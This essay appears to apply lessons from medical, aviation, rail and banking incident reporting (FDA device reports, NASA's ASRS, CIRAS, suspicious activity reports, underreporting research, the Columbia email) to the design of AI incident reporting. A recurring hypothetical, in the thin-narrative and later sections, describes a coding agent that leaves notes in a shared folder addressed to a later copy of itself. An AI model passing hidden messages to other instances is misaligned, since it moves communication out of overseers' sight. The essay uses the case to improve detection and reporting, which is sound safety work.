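A wrong category can do harm even when the right one exists and everybody understands it. In the United States, reports of injuries that a medical device may have caused go to a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. The reporter classifies the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or "other", and describes it in a narrative. The FDA requires the reporter to choose "death" if the device may have contributed to a death or if nobody knows why the patient died.

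Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, searched the narratives from 1991 to 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired" and found 290,141 reports. Reporters had classified 151,145 of these as deaths and had put the rest in another category or none. After reading a sample of the rest, the researchers estimated that the patient had died in 23% of them, or about 31,552 reports. Reporters had therefore left roughly 17% of all the deaths in these reports out of the death category.

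Some of those reporters may have chosen correctly, because the rule does not cover a death that plainly had nothing to do with the device. But the FDA routinely does a full review only of reports classified as deaths, so a reporter who ticks "malfunction" and then writes that the patient died may have kept the report from getting that review. According to CTSNet's *Miscategorization of Deaths in the US Food and Drug Administration Adverse Events Database*, an earlier study of two heart devices found that reporters had misclassified 17.5% of patient deaths for one device and 24.7% for the other.

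Software that compares the narrative with the ticked box would catch many of these reports, and so would a direct question on the form about whether the patient died, but no new category would help.

### Symptoms that no question mentioned

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the US government's v-safe smartphone system sent people short health surveys after each dose. The surveys asked about specific reactions and then invited people to describe any other symptoms. Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Menstrual irregularities and vaginal bleeding after COVID-19 vaccination reported to v-safe*, used a language model to search the written answers and found that 63,815 people had described changes in their periods or unexpected vaginal bleeding. Nearly all were women, and they made up 1.0% of the almost six million women who took part.

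The timing of periods was the most common subject, followed by how severe the symptoms were. Women who had started bleeding again after menopause were more likely than the others to seek medical care.

The 1% cannot be used to estimate how many women had such changes. A direct question would probably have produced a much higher figure, as lists did in the survey experiments. Part of that higher figure would have reflected ordinary variation, since periods often change for other reasons. Wong and colleagues said their study could not establish whether the vaccine caused the changes.

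Other reporting systems received similar accounts. The main US database for vaccine side effects had no question about menstruation either, yet more than 11,000 people had reported a problem with it by April 2022, according to *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study*. Britain's Yellow Card scheme received over 50,000 such reports. Researchers then ran studies that followed women's cycles. *Association between COVID-19 vaccination and menstruation* reviewed 53 publications up to October 2023 and found that most of them linked vaccination to temporary changes in cycle length, pain and the amount of bleeding. Many of the studies had weaknesses, such as having no unvaccinated comparison group, but the free-text reports appear to have described a real effect that the questions had left out.

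Wong and colleagues searched v-safe's free-text responses for menstrual symptoms because anecdotal reports had already drawn attention to them. The open question preserved tens of thousands of accounts that a list would have lost, and researchers could examine them once they knew what to look for. The study cannot show whether anyone would have noticed the subject from the text alone, without the anecdotes.

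### Building categories from what people wrote

Free text can also supply the categories that a form lacks. Researchers in Australia used it to classify computer problems in health care. They searched 42,616 incident reports from one state and found 99 that involved computers. They read a quarter of these and grouped the problems that people had described, without starting from an existing list. Two coders then sorted the remaining reports independently. The resulting classification had 32 types of problem, covering information that went wrong as it entered the system, moved through it or came out, as well as general technical faults.

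In *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety problems*, Magrabi and colleagues (2012) applied their classification to 436 events from the FDA's device database and had to add four categories, for software functions, system configuration, network configuration and connections with other devices. They attributed 96% of the problems in these reports to the machine and 4% to the way people interacted with it, compared with 55% and 45% in the Australian reports.

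The two sets of reports came from different sources. Health professionals wrote the Australian ones, while the FDA requires manufacturers to report and makes it optional for doctors and patients. A manufacturer can describe a configuration fault well but may never hear about a nurse who misread a crowded screen. A taxonomy built from narratives will therefore reflect who wrote them, and a company that builds one for AI incidents from its engineers' reports should expect it to miss problems that customers would have noticed.

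The expanded list has lasted well. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2020) cited a review in which ten of 18 investigations of health computer incidents had used this classification. This suggests that categories drawn from people's own accounts can be stable enough for counting, provided that someone reads new accounts and adds any missing categories.

### AI-enabled medical devices

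Reports about medical devices that use AI go into the same FDA database, whose categories are older than most of the devices. The agency had authorised 950 such devices by August 2024, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 691 devices and found reports of adverse events for only 36 (5.2%). Reporters had classified 458 of the 489 events as malfunctions, 30 as injuries and one as a death.

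The other 655 devices may have worked well, or they may have made errors that nobody recognised as reportable. For example, if an AI system marks a scan as normal and the radiologist agrees, the patient may learn of the tumour a year later, when few people would think of the software. Since 94% of the reports are labelled "malfunction", the classification barely helps distinguish a model that misread an image from a machine that would not switch on.

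A second set of codes describes the device problem in more detail. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) used that set's 27 top-level categories, one of which covers software problems in both ordinary programs and AI systems. At that level, a model that has become less accurate since the hospital bought a new scanner falls into the same category as a program that crashes.

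Researchers cannot easily find the AI reports to read them. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) had to screen reports from several countries by hand, because the official names for device types include no code for AI. The language-processing software it tried was not accurate enough for such complex material. The reports also varied in how much detail they gave. The narratives may therefore contain information about how AI devices fail, but nobody yet knows how much.

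### When the narrative is too thin

Free text is useful only if people write something informative, and often they don't. The average paroxetine withdrawal report contained about 40 words, and more than half of these reports had nothing in the field for the reporter's comments. The complete text of one suicide report was "Suicide by cutting his throat." In the German stroke registry, 2,068 of the 11,216 free-text entries were only "yes" or "no".

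The most direct evidence that narratives often lack needed detail comes from Australian hospitals. In *Mapping the limits of safety reporting systems in health care*, Thomas, Schultz and colleagues (2011) examined 487 reports in which staff had confused one patient with another, for example by giving someone a different patient's medicine. Every report made clear what had happened, and 59.1% made clear how someone had discovered the mistake. But only 52 reports (10.7%) contained enough detail to classify the kind of error behind it, such as a lapse of attention or a wrong decision.

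That last test was hard because a nurse who finds the wrong name on a blood sample may not know whether a colleague was distracted or had misunderstood a procedure, and the incident form may not include a question about it. The result still matters for interpretive observations, because most of what the reports lacked was interpretation. People described the events they could see but not why they thought those events had occurred. An empty box labelled "describe what happened" seems to encourage descriptions without explanations.

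Thomas and colleagues also argued that hospitals collect far more reports than they need. They sorted the 487 reports into 43 types of incident, and half of the types appeared in the first 13.5%, or about 66 reports. After 400 reports they found no new types. Because an Australian state may receive 30,000 to 100,000 reports a year, they recommended studying fewer reports in greater depth.

This is persuasive for common problems, since the five most frequent types accounted for 60% of the reports, but less so for rare ones. The second half of the types took roughly another 300 reports to appear, and 22 of the 43 types had three examples or fewer. Someone who stopped reading early would have had a good picture of medicines going to the wrong patient but could have missed several of the unusual cases. The researchers also found their sample by searching for the words "patient identification",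 so it left out any incident that nobody had described in those terms.

They suggested that hospitals choose some reports, partly at random and partly by risk, and telephone the people involved for more detail, which would help with both kinds of problem. The MHRA had to be selective about whom it asked for more detail, because it received around 60,000 new reports a year and lack of time was already one reason why doctors did not send them. It concentrated on serious reactions with important details missing, a rule that would leave out a puzzling observation that had harmed nobody. If the engineer who found the coding agent's notes reports only "odd text files in shared folder", an analyst has no reason to think of agents communicating with each other. A short call would be enough to learn that the notes seemed to address a later copy of the agent, but nobody would make that call under a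 rule like the MHRA's.

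## How have aviation, rail and banking handled accounts that fit no category?

Analysts at the US Aviation Safety Reporting System do make calls like that. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system's founding to a 1974 crash. In October of that year, a crew approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. The FAA agreed to pay for the reporting system but asked NASA to run it, because pilots would not have trusted an agency that could also punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, the US pilots' association.

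### Expert readers and a telephone

NASA has a general reporting form and separate versions for controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators, but most reporters never see them. In the *Supporting Statement* it filed with the White House budget office in 2025, NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year. About 107,100 of these (85%) come through airlines, which use their own forms and forward only selected fields. If an airline's form has no room for an observation, NASA can't recover it later, even if its own form would have had room.

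According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, give the report a broad category, group it with any others about the same event and decide whether it needs full analysis. If it does, an analyst codes it in detail and may phone the reporter about anything unclear, in which case the answers go into the record.

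NASA has to call the reporter early because it then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes everything that could identify anyone and destroys the original report. The public database keeps the narrative alongside the codes, which are used for searching and analysis, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. Anyone who doubts a code can read the pilot's own words, but nobody can call the pilot again. The British drug regulator kept its original cards and could go back to the doctors, an option NASA gave up so that reporters would trust it.

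The strip can protect the pilot from a penalty. The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking a rule if they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation on record for the previous five years. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule. Immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report, but it probably tilts the reports towards broken rules, because a pilot who merely noticed something odd gains nothing from it. NASA still welcomes reports however insignificant the event seemed.

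The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Experts look at all of them, but NASA gives no figure for the share that goes on to full analysis. That share is probably small, judging by the budget. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per expected report. If an hour of an expert's time costs $100, which is a guess, that buys about 14 minutes per report. The same money has to cover screening by two people, as well as the calls, coding and checks on selected reports. Even so, this is far more attention than England's national patient safety team can give each record. Screening the roughly 3.3 million records that England now collects each year would cost around $80 million at NASA's cost per report.

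A single report can be enough for an alert. When a report describes a hazard, such as a defective navigation aid or a confusing procedure, analysts send the anonymised details to whoever can fix it. In 2023 they raised a problem with a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed the pattern running in different directions, and said it should have the charts corrected by October. Other alerts have less effect. After one about ramp procedures at Charlotte, the airport concluded that a controller had simply given a crew the wrong instructions. NASA does not verify reports and can't order repairs, so an alert is only a request for someone else to look into the problem. By April 2026 NASA had sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

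Of 1,556 such alerts from 2014 to 2023, 214 had the subject "other", making it the third most common after airport facilities and aircraft systems. Analysts read the account before deciding whether to issue an alert, so a hazard that fits no category can still prompt one.

### Do two coders read an account the same way?

Britain's confidential reporting scheme for rail staff, CIRAS, relied even more on the reporter's words. The University of Strathclyde ran the original pilot for the train company ScotRail. The scheme grew to cover the whole main line after the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999, which killed 31 people (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017, *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting*). Its interviewers hear admissions that few people would make to an employer, such as having fallen asleep at the controls, according to the trade magazine RailStaff.

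Confidentiality prevented the researchers from checking a driver's account against other records. In *The Application of the Hermeneutic Process to Qualitative Safety Data*, Wallace, Ross and Davies (2003) proposed testing instead whether separate readers of the same account interpret it the same way. They named their method after hermeneutics, the theory of interpreting texts, and took its outline from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur.

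*Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management* (Ross and Plunkett, 2004) describes how reports were collected and coded. An interviewer telephoned the person who had sent the report and let them tell the story without choosing from a list. Staff recorded the interview and transcribed it in full. Coders then used a taxonomy to mark each issue in the transcript as present (1) or absent (0), while software kept a record from their first thoughts to their final decisions. The coders compared results, discussed the passages they had read differently and repeated the trial until they agreed well enough to begin counting the issues.

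Ross and Plunkett do not say how much agreement was enough for CIRAS, but they show why the type of agreement measured matters. In an earlier test of codes for root causes, two sets of coding had very similar overall patterns, with a correlation of 0.837 (1 would be a perfect match), but agreement on individual cases was only 42%.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Two coders each sort the same 100 reports into three categories.

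| | Second coder: communication | Second coder: training | Second coder: equipment | First coder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: communication | 27 | 15 | 8 | 50 |
| First coder: training | 13 | 10 | 7 | 30 |
| First coder: equipment | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Second coder's total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The two coders' bar charts would be identical, but the coders chose the same category for only 42 of the 100 reports (27 + 10 + 5). Coders who assigned categories at random in the same proportions would agree on about 38, since 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. An engineer looking for a faulty part would get 20 "equipment" reports from either coder, but only five reports would be in both sets.

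A steady chart is therefore poor evidence that individual reports are coded correctly. The totals may still show roughly which problems are common, if the coders' mistakes cancel out. Small counts are less reliable, because coding this loose would scatter the first few reports of a new hazard across categories. Comparisons between two hospitals or companies are also doubtful if each has its own coders, because any difference may come from how they code.

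Expertise alone doesn't make coders agree. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested a well-known taxonomy of human error on incidents from military air traffic control, and found low agreement on categories both among controllers and among human factors specialists. High agreement wouldn't prove that the codes were correct either, since coders who trained together can share a blind spot, and discussion may persuade a lone dissenter to drop the reading that mattered. I expect an account that coders keep disagreeing about to be a good candidate for a novel observation. Recording these disagreements would produce a list of candidates with little extra work.

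Once coders agree, analysts can apply ordinary statistics to what people said. Ross and Plunkett took 551 CIRAS reports from 40 weeks, worked out how often fatigue normally came up, and set a warning for any week whose count had a probability below 5%. Over 64 weeks the warning went off once, in Easter week 2001, two weeks after the clocks and shift patterns changed. Those changes could plausibly explain it, but a single warning is weak evidence because a 5% threshold can produce about three false warnings in 64 weeks even when nothing has changed.

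Drivers at one train company passed 169 red signals in five years, and a disproportionate number of these incidents involved one model of diesel train, the Class 156. The company looked at problem signals, the drivers' records, fallen leaves and gradients, but none explained the pattern. Researchers then asked groups of drivers what was wrong with the 156. At first the drivers had no idea, and some praised its brakes. Eventually a few mentioned that the 156 ran on the more monotonous routes, where they found it harder to pay attention. The records fitted this explanation, since incidents with the 156 more often involved setting off against a red signal than failing to stop at one.

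The company had sorted its incidents by type of train because that was what it recorded, and nobody had thought to sort them by how dull the route was. Even when it questioned the drivers, the company assumed that the train was at fault. Their answer kept it from altering a train that had nothing wrong with it. Ross and Plunkett did not yet know whether the company's review of shifts and station procedures had reduced the number of incidents.

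### Two reports on the same customer

US banks must file a Currency Transaction Report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. The form has 57 fields, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. The threshold dates from 1972, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. In 1992 Congress authorised the Suspicious Activity Report, which banks file when they suspect a crime. Banks send both reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

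In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Dixon compare the two as models for AI. The suspicious activity report has free-text fields, room for extra pages, and many categories that FinCEN updates as new trends emerge. They consider this report messier and harder to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime.

They give no figures for this, but the US tax agency's criminal investigators publish some. Of the investigations they opened because of a filing of this kind in 2023–25, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency report (IRS, 2026). Yet banks filed 20.5 million currency reports in fiscal 2024 and only 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). This comparison overstates the value of free text, because banks file a suspicious activity report when someone there already thinks there is something to investigate. Such reports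 would probably start more investigations than currency reports even if they consisted entirely of tick-boxes.

Structured reports can be useful to law enforcement. GAO surveyed the agencies with direct access to currency reports, and nearly all used them and thought them important. They valued fields that are easy to search, such as account numbers and locations. But over ten years they opened only about 5.4% of the reports in FinCEN's main system. FinCEN had added the customer's gender and an industry code because investigators said these would help, but about 60% of agencies rarely or never used the gender field, and 75% rarely or never used the industry code.

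The currency report also shows that a category's meaning can change while its definition stays the same. Adjusted for inflation, the 1972 threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. The rule used to cover very large sums and now covers many ordinary ones, so counts across those fifty years don't measure the same thing.

Financial institutions still file many reports under "other", even after the categories were revised. FinCEN (2024) put about 3.17 million filings for fiscal 2023 under "Other Suspicious Activities", compared with 1.75 million under fraud. That heading has its own list of options, so not all of these filings are unclassified, but an investigator who searches by main heading will find more reports there than under any other heading.

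Asking banks to report their suspicions is known to cause defensive filing, in which a bank reports something mainly to protect itself. A bank that misses a crime may face a penalty, while a needless report takes only staff time. If the penalty were $1 million and a report cost $100, filing would save the bank money on average whenever the chance of a penalty was above 1 in 10,000, so staff would report many things they didn't believe were crimes. Filings rose by 8% in 2025 to a record 4.1 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). That figure was evidently counted on a different basis from the 4.7 million for fiscal 2024.

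The government accepts there is a problem. In a notice from FinCEN (2025), a Treasury official objected to reports "overwhelming the system with noise". FinCEN (2026) then proposed letting banks focus on higher-risk activity. The rules were still proposals in late October, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Pilots also write reports partly to protect themselves, so self-interest alone does not ruin a reporting system. But a pilot's immunity covers an actual event, and the pilot gains nothing by inventing a vague worry, whereas a bank can gain from reporting almost anything. If an AI law punished companies for failing to report and set a vague threshold for what to report, they would probably write narratives like the banks'.

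### Copying the filing cabinets

In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, most of them of only historical interest. Macrae cites this example from a British government report and argues that health care copied the airlines' collections of reports but not their teams of investigators. In an airline, he argues, an incident report serves to prompt an investigation. The report may be brief, ambiguous or wrong, but it becomes useful because a safety team that is independent of line managers, and answers directly to the board, finds out what happened and works with staff to fix it. Managers then have to account for the improvements they made.

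Hospitals built forms, taxonomies and charts instead, and treated a growing number of reports as a sign of success. Macrae notes that airlines worry about receiving too many. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the English national system were falls. Macrae thinks hospitals could record common falls better by other means and leave the reporting system for serious, unusual or unexpected events. He would also give staff specific criteria for what to report, change these as risks change, and always keep a residual category for anything else relevant to safety.

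His account partly fits what NASA does. NASA doesn't investigate reports itself, and its alerts work because the airport or chart office that receives them can check the problem. The essay doesn't measure how much of aviation's safety comes from this kind of follow-up, and airlines had been investigating accidents for decades before they had reporting systems. Hospitals might therefore gain less from adding investigators than he hopes.

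Macrae also says that reports need little detail, because an investigation will supply it. This is right for his example, a patient who receives medicine meant for someone else, because that fact alone justifies an inquiry. The engineer who found the coding agent's notes has no such fact to report, so his advice to keep reports short suits plain events much better than interpretive ones.

### What would work for AI

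Investigation is the weakest part of AI incident reporting too. Wei and Heim describe the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as still immature, so anyone building a database now could easily repeat health care's mistake.

Much of what NASA and CIRAS do would work for AI without much change. An AI company could have two people read each report within a week, phone the reporter before removing the name, and keep the narrative alongside the codes. It could also test whether its coders assign the same codes to each report, and warn others on the basis of a single account. Judging by NASA's budget, this need not be expensive.

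NASA also runs a similar scheme for US railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which is expected to receive about 4,000 reports a year. Agreements between the railways and their regulator protect reporters from discipline by their employer as well as from fines. This is a better precedent for AI than the FAA's immunity, because engineers at AI companies can lose their jobs but don't need a licence to work.

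Other features depend on aviation being a small professional world. A former airline pilot who reads a pilot's report knows what the cockpit looked like and can tell when something is odd. The people best able to judge a coding agent's notes mostly work for the companies that build such agents, so independent expert readers are hard to find. It is also harder to keep reports about agents anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without names could come from any of them. If only one company runs a certain kind of agent, the details that make a report useful also reveal the company, and perhaps the team.

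An alert about a chart has an obvious recipient, but Wei and Heim point out that knowledge of AI incidents may be spread along a complicated supply chain. They compare this to pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison centres and several government departments each have some of the information. The public can't write reports the way pilots do, and one form is unlikely to suit everyone. Even within aviation, the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups. NASA's model therefore seems to fit reports from engineers at AI companies best. Reports from users would need more follow-up calls, and readers who don't expect technical language.

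All three systems also depend on someone deciding to write a report. Immunity can remove the fear of a fine, but not the fear of ridicule that has kept pilots from reporting objects they could not explain.

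## Why do people hold back what they cannot prove?

Doctors share that fear of ridicule. In 1976 William Inman, a pioneer of drug safety monitoring in Britain, listed the reasons doctors fail to report suspected drug reactions and called them the seven deadly sins. One was diffidence, the fear of appearing ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion. He also blamed ignorance of what to report and how, lethargy, fear of a lawsuit, complacency (the belief that only safe drugs reach the market) and indifference (the belief that a single case adds nothing to medical knowledge). Later writers have extended the list to nine or more reasons, including insecurity, the belief that nobody can really tell whether a drug caused a particular reaction.

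Diffident doctors get closer to reporting than most people who stay silent. They have noticed a patient's reaction, suspect the drug and know where to send the report, but they hold back because they worry about what the reader will think of them.

### Shares of studies, not of people

Two reviews, by overlapping teams, counted how often studies of under-reporting mention each reason for it. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed 45 studies and found that 72% mentioned diffidence. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) covered 65 studies and found that 44.6% did.

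Both figures are percentages of studies, so a survey in which one nurse in ten feared looking foolish counts as much as one in which nine in ten did. The fall from 72% to 44.6% is therefore not evidence that health workers have become bolder. The two figures are also hard to compare. No whole number of studies out of 45 comes to 72%, so the older review evidently calculated its percentage from fewer than 45 studies, whereas the newer one used all 65. The older studies came mostly from Europe and the newer ones mostly from Asia and Africa. Very few of the newer surveys used Inman's reasons as questions, so the reviewers had to decide which reason each answer matched.

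García-Abeijon and colleagues also worked out what share of respondents typically gave each reason, in the studies that mentioned it.

| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 65 studies | Typical share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time, effort or motivation (lethargy) | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Fear of appearing foolish (diffidence) | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Doubt that anyone can establish the cause (insecurity) | 33.8% | 34.4% |
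| Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Lack of feedback | 9.2% | 29.4% |

Only six studies mention feedback, but their respondents gave it as a reason slightly more often than respondents elsewhere gave diffidence. Most of the other surveys probably never asked about feedback, which suggests that the study counts in the first column depend partly on what researchers put in their questionnaires.

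Studies like these can show that many health professionals, when asked, give fear of looking foolish as a reason for not reporting, but not how many reports that fear prevents. Most of them surveyed people once, with response rates from 16.4% to 100%, and none described the people who didn't answer. Respondents may also find it easier to admit to being busy than to being embarrassed, in which case the surveys understate how common this fear is. Three studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not, but reporting may have made people more confident, rather than confidence making them more likely to report.

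### How much evidence does a suspicion need?

A competent doctor can feel foolish about a suspicion, even though the regulator asks for suspicions. Due (2024), in *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions*, argues that staying silent involves a judgement about how much evidence a claim needs. Anyone who classifies an ambiguous case can be wrong in two ways, and has to decide which mistake is worse. In his example, two radiologists see the same thing in an unclear scan, but the one who worries more about missing a disease calls it abnormal and the one who worries more about treating a healthy person does not.

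Due applies this to three of the sins. An insecure doctor sees an ambiguous reaction and decides it isn't a suspected drug reaction. An indifferent doctor accepts that it is one but thinks a single case is worthless. A diffident doctor may accept that it is one and that single cases can help, but still not report it because colleagues might think the report naive. All three set too high a standard of evidence for a form that needs only a suspicion.

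Due traces the high standard partly to evidence-based medicine, which usually ranks controlled trials near the top and anecdotes at the bottom. One of its standard handbooks stresses control groups even for deciding whether a drug caused harm. Due concedes that evidence-based medicine can't have created the sins, since Inman wrote his list more than a decade before the movement took hold, but he claims that it entrenches them.

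Suppose a suspicion has probability *p* of being right, reporting a real problem brings a benefit *B*, and a false alarm causes a loss *C*. Reporting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose an AI company spends four hours checking each false alarm, while an early warning of a real problem saves it 400. The company should want to hear any suspicion that has more than a 4/404 chance, or about 1%, of being true. But if being wrong would embarrass the engineer who found the coding agent's notes as much as being right would please them, *B* equals *C*, and the engineer will report only suspicions that are more likely than not to be true. The company then won't hear any suspicion with a probability between 1% and 50%. The banks in the previous section had the opposite problem, because they feared penalties and reported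 too much.

Under this rule, the company can get more reports by making it less embarrassing to be wrong, even if nobody becomes more certain. Due favours a slogan that drug safety specialists use, "when in doubt, report". He mentions the danger of too many reports but thinks his framework rules it out, because people should replace any values that cause over-reporting. But they may not do so, and the banks' filings suggest that over-reporting is a hard habit to break.

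His paper is a philosophical argument with no data of its own. It quotes the two reviews' figures as if they were shares of cases in which somebody failed to report, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

Research on patients offers some indirect support for the idea that diffidence comes from professional training and the opinion of colleagues. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, reviewed 13 studies. Ignorance was a reason for underreporting in ten, and complacency and lethargy in six each, but diffidence was not among the reasons they found. However, Costa and colleagues suggest that patients give fewer reasons because they know less about drug monitoring, and 13 studies are too few to rule out that nobody asked patients about diffidence.

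### The unspoken rule about solid data

Business researchers have found a similar standard of evidence in ordinary workplaces. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. They first interviewed employees at a large corporation, who held back even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to test whether the same beliefs existed elsewhere. In two further studies, they developed questionnaires to measure five of these beliefs and found that the beliefs helped predict silence even after accounting for other known influences.

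One of the five rules is that employees need solid data or a solution before raising a problem. The others are that they shouldn't bypass the boss, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss, that the boss will take criticism of a procedure personally, and that speaking up harms their careers. The rule about data discourages people from reporting novel observations, which have no data behind them yet, and interpretive ones, which may never have data that would satisfy a sceptic. Following the rule can still seem polite, since managers have limited time and a half-formed worry uses some of it.

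The effect of this rule by itself is less clear. *Managing insidious barriers to upward communication in organizations* tested the five beliefs on 1,032 employees and found that the rule about solid data predicted whether people spoke to their leaders, but only in combination with another factor. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, found that such beliefs are generally stable. If so, a manager's announcement that all concerns are welcome is unlikely to change them quickly.

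### Concerns too vague for the form

*Making soft intelligence hard* (Martin, Aveling and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of this rule in hospitals with formal reporting systems. It draws on interviews with 165 people at three teaching hospitals in two countries, 57 of them leaders or senior managers and 108 front-line staff. All three hospitals had plenty of ways to raise a concern, and leaders said they wanted to hear about anything. One medical director said that when a receptionist now comes to him or a colleague, worried that something will go wrong again, almost everyone agrees that it is a concern and tells the receptionist to fill out an incident report.

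That advice means the receptionist has to substantiate a worry. Staff knew that a formal report would start an inquiry, that managers would ask the other side for its version, and that somebody could lose their job. They had little trouble reporting a wrong dose, but held back when they had only a feeling about a colleague's competence or behaviour, or weren't sure they knew the whole story. One doctor said it was uncomfortable to break up a visceral experience to fit artificial structures.

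Some people spent a long time gathering support before reporting a concern. Two trainee doctors at a gastroenterology clinic independently noticed that the senior doctor smelled of alcohol. They talked to each other for about three days before they went to the head of their training programme. Another member of staff started a log of a colleague's behaviour, with dates and times. The first case involved a possibly drunk doctor treating patients and two witnesses who agreed, so a lone witness to something less obvious might wait even longer.

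*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* (Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues, 2022), a second analysis of the same interviews, looked at how staff decide that something is a concern and that they are the right person to raise it. One person watched a doctor insert a chest drain while the patient seemed to be in excruciating pain. They wondered whether the doctor was doing it wrong but said nothing, because they had never put in a drain themselves. Someone else reported that a laboratory result took two days to arrive. The result was normal, but a dangerous one could have been just as late.

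Nobody had established that an error had caused harm in either case. Anyone could check the delay, but the other observation depended on judging how much pain is too much. The person who reported the delay could also explain why it was concerning without accusing anyone.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues also found that staff stop noticing problems that everyone around them accepts. A newly arrived clinician thought the hospital's process for ordering blood was looser than at other places he had worked, but said that people accept it after a while. An organisation might therefore learn about such problems by asking new staff what seems odd before they get used to it.

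Martin and colleagues think that incident reporting systems are vital, but that no improvement to them will fully solve this problem, because formal procedures require clarity that early concerns lack. Making the form easier to find or promising that nobody will be blamed would still leave the reporter facing an official process. They suggest letting colleagues settle some problems among themselves, with a plan for what to do if that fails, and having leaders make time to listen informally without promising to act. Some managers already did this, for example by having coffee with nurses, and thought they heard more as a result.

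The evidence for these remedies is thin. It comes from interviews with volunteers at three hospitals that took a strong interest in safety, and nobody counted how many concerns reached managers with and without the informal conversations. Many of the concerns were also about colleagues. The engineer with the agent's notes does not directly accuse anyone, so has less to fear in that respect, but still has to explain why a harmless text file seems worrying.

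A reporting system that receives few reports is hard to interpret because its database includes neither the people who withheld a concern nor those who had none. *Walking the Plank*, which proposes an experimental way to study this silence, separates the two groups.

### An unsent email about Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Cameras had recorded the impact, but not clearly enough to show the damage, so NASA engineers wanted outside agencies to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that engineers had made three separate requests for images but received none.

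Rodney Rocha helped lead the team assessing the damage. On 22 January, after learning that shuttle managers would not ask for images, he wrote an email calling this the wrong answer and "bordering on irresponsible". He warned of potentially grave hazards and cited the message on NASA safety posters that staff should say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

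Rocha gave one of Detert and Edmondson's rules, about not bypassing the boss, as his reason for holding back. Another, about having solid data, had already shaped the decision he objected to. Managers wanted the engineers to show that they needed images, but without images the engineers couldn't assess the damage well enough to do so. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally require proof that it was safe.

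Rocha's draft admitted that even with images his team might not reach a confident answer. He was also wrong about which part was damaged. He feared for the heat-resistant tiles around the landing gear door, but investigators concluded that the foam had made a hole in a carbon panel on the wing's front edge. He would have answered correctly if a form had asked what he wanted someone to check, but not if it had asked him to name the fault.

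One more email from Rocha might not have changed anything. He had already asked for outside help, so people on the management side knew about the request, though not how strongly he objected. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the missions with usable pictures, and managers had come to see this as a maintenance issue. The board thought a rescue or repair might have been possible if NASA had learned of the damage early, but either would have been very risky. Accident investigations also uncover the objections that turned out to be justified, while nobody knows how many similar emails engineers left unsent before flights that landed safely.

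### Pilots and unexplained objects

A pilot who sees an object they can't identify may doubt that anyone will believe them, whereas Rocha's colleagues at least agreed that foam could hit a wing. The immunity that comes with a report to NASA doesn't help a pilot who has broken no rule. Most reports also go through the airlines, where colleagues may see them first.

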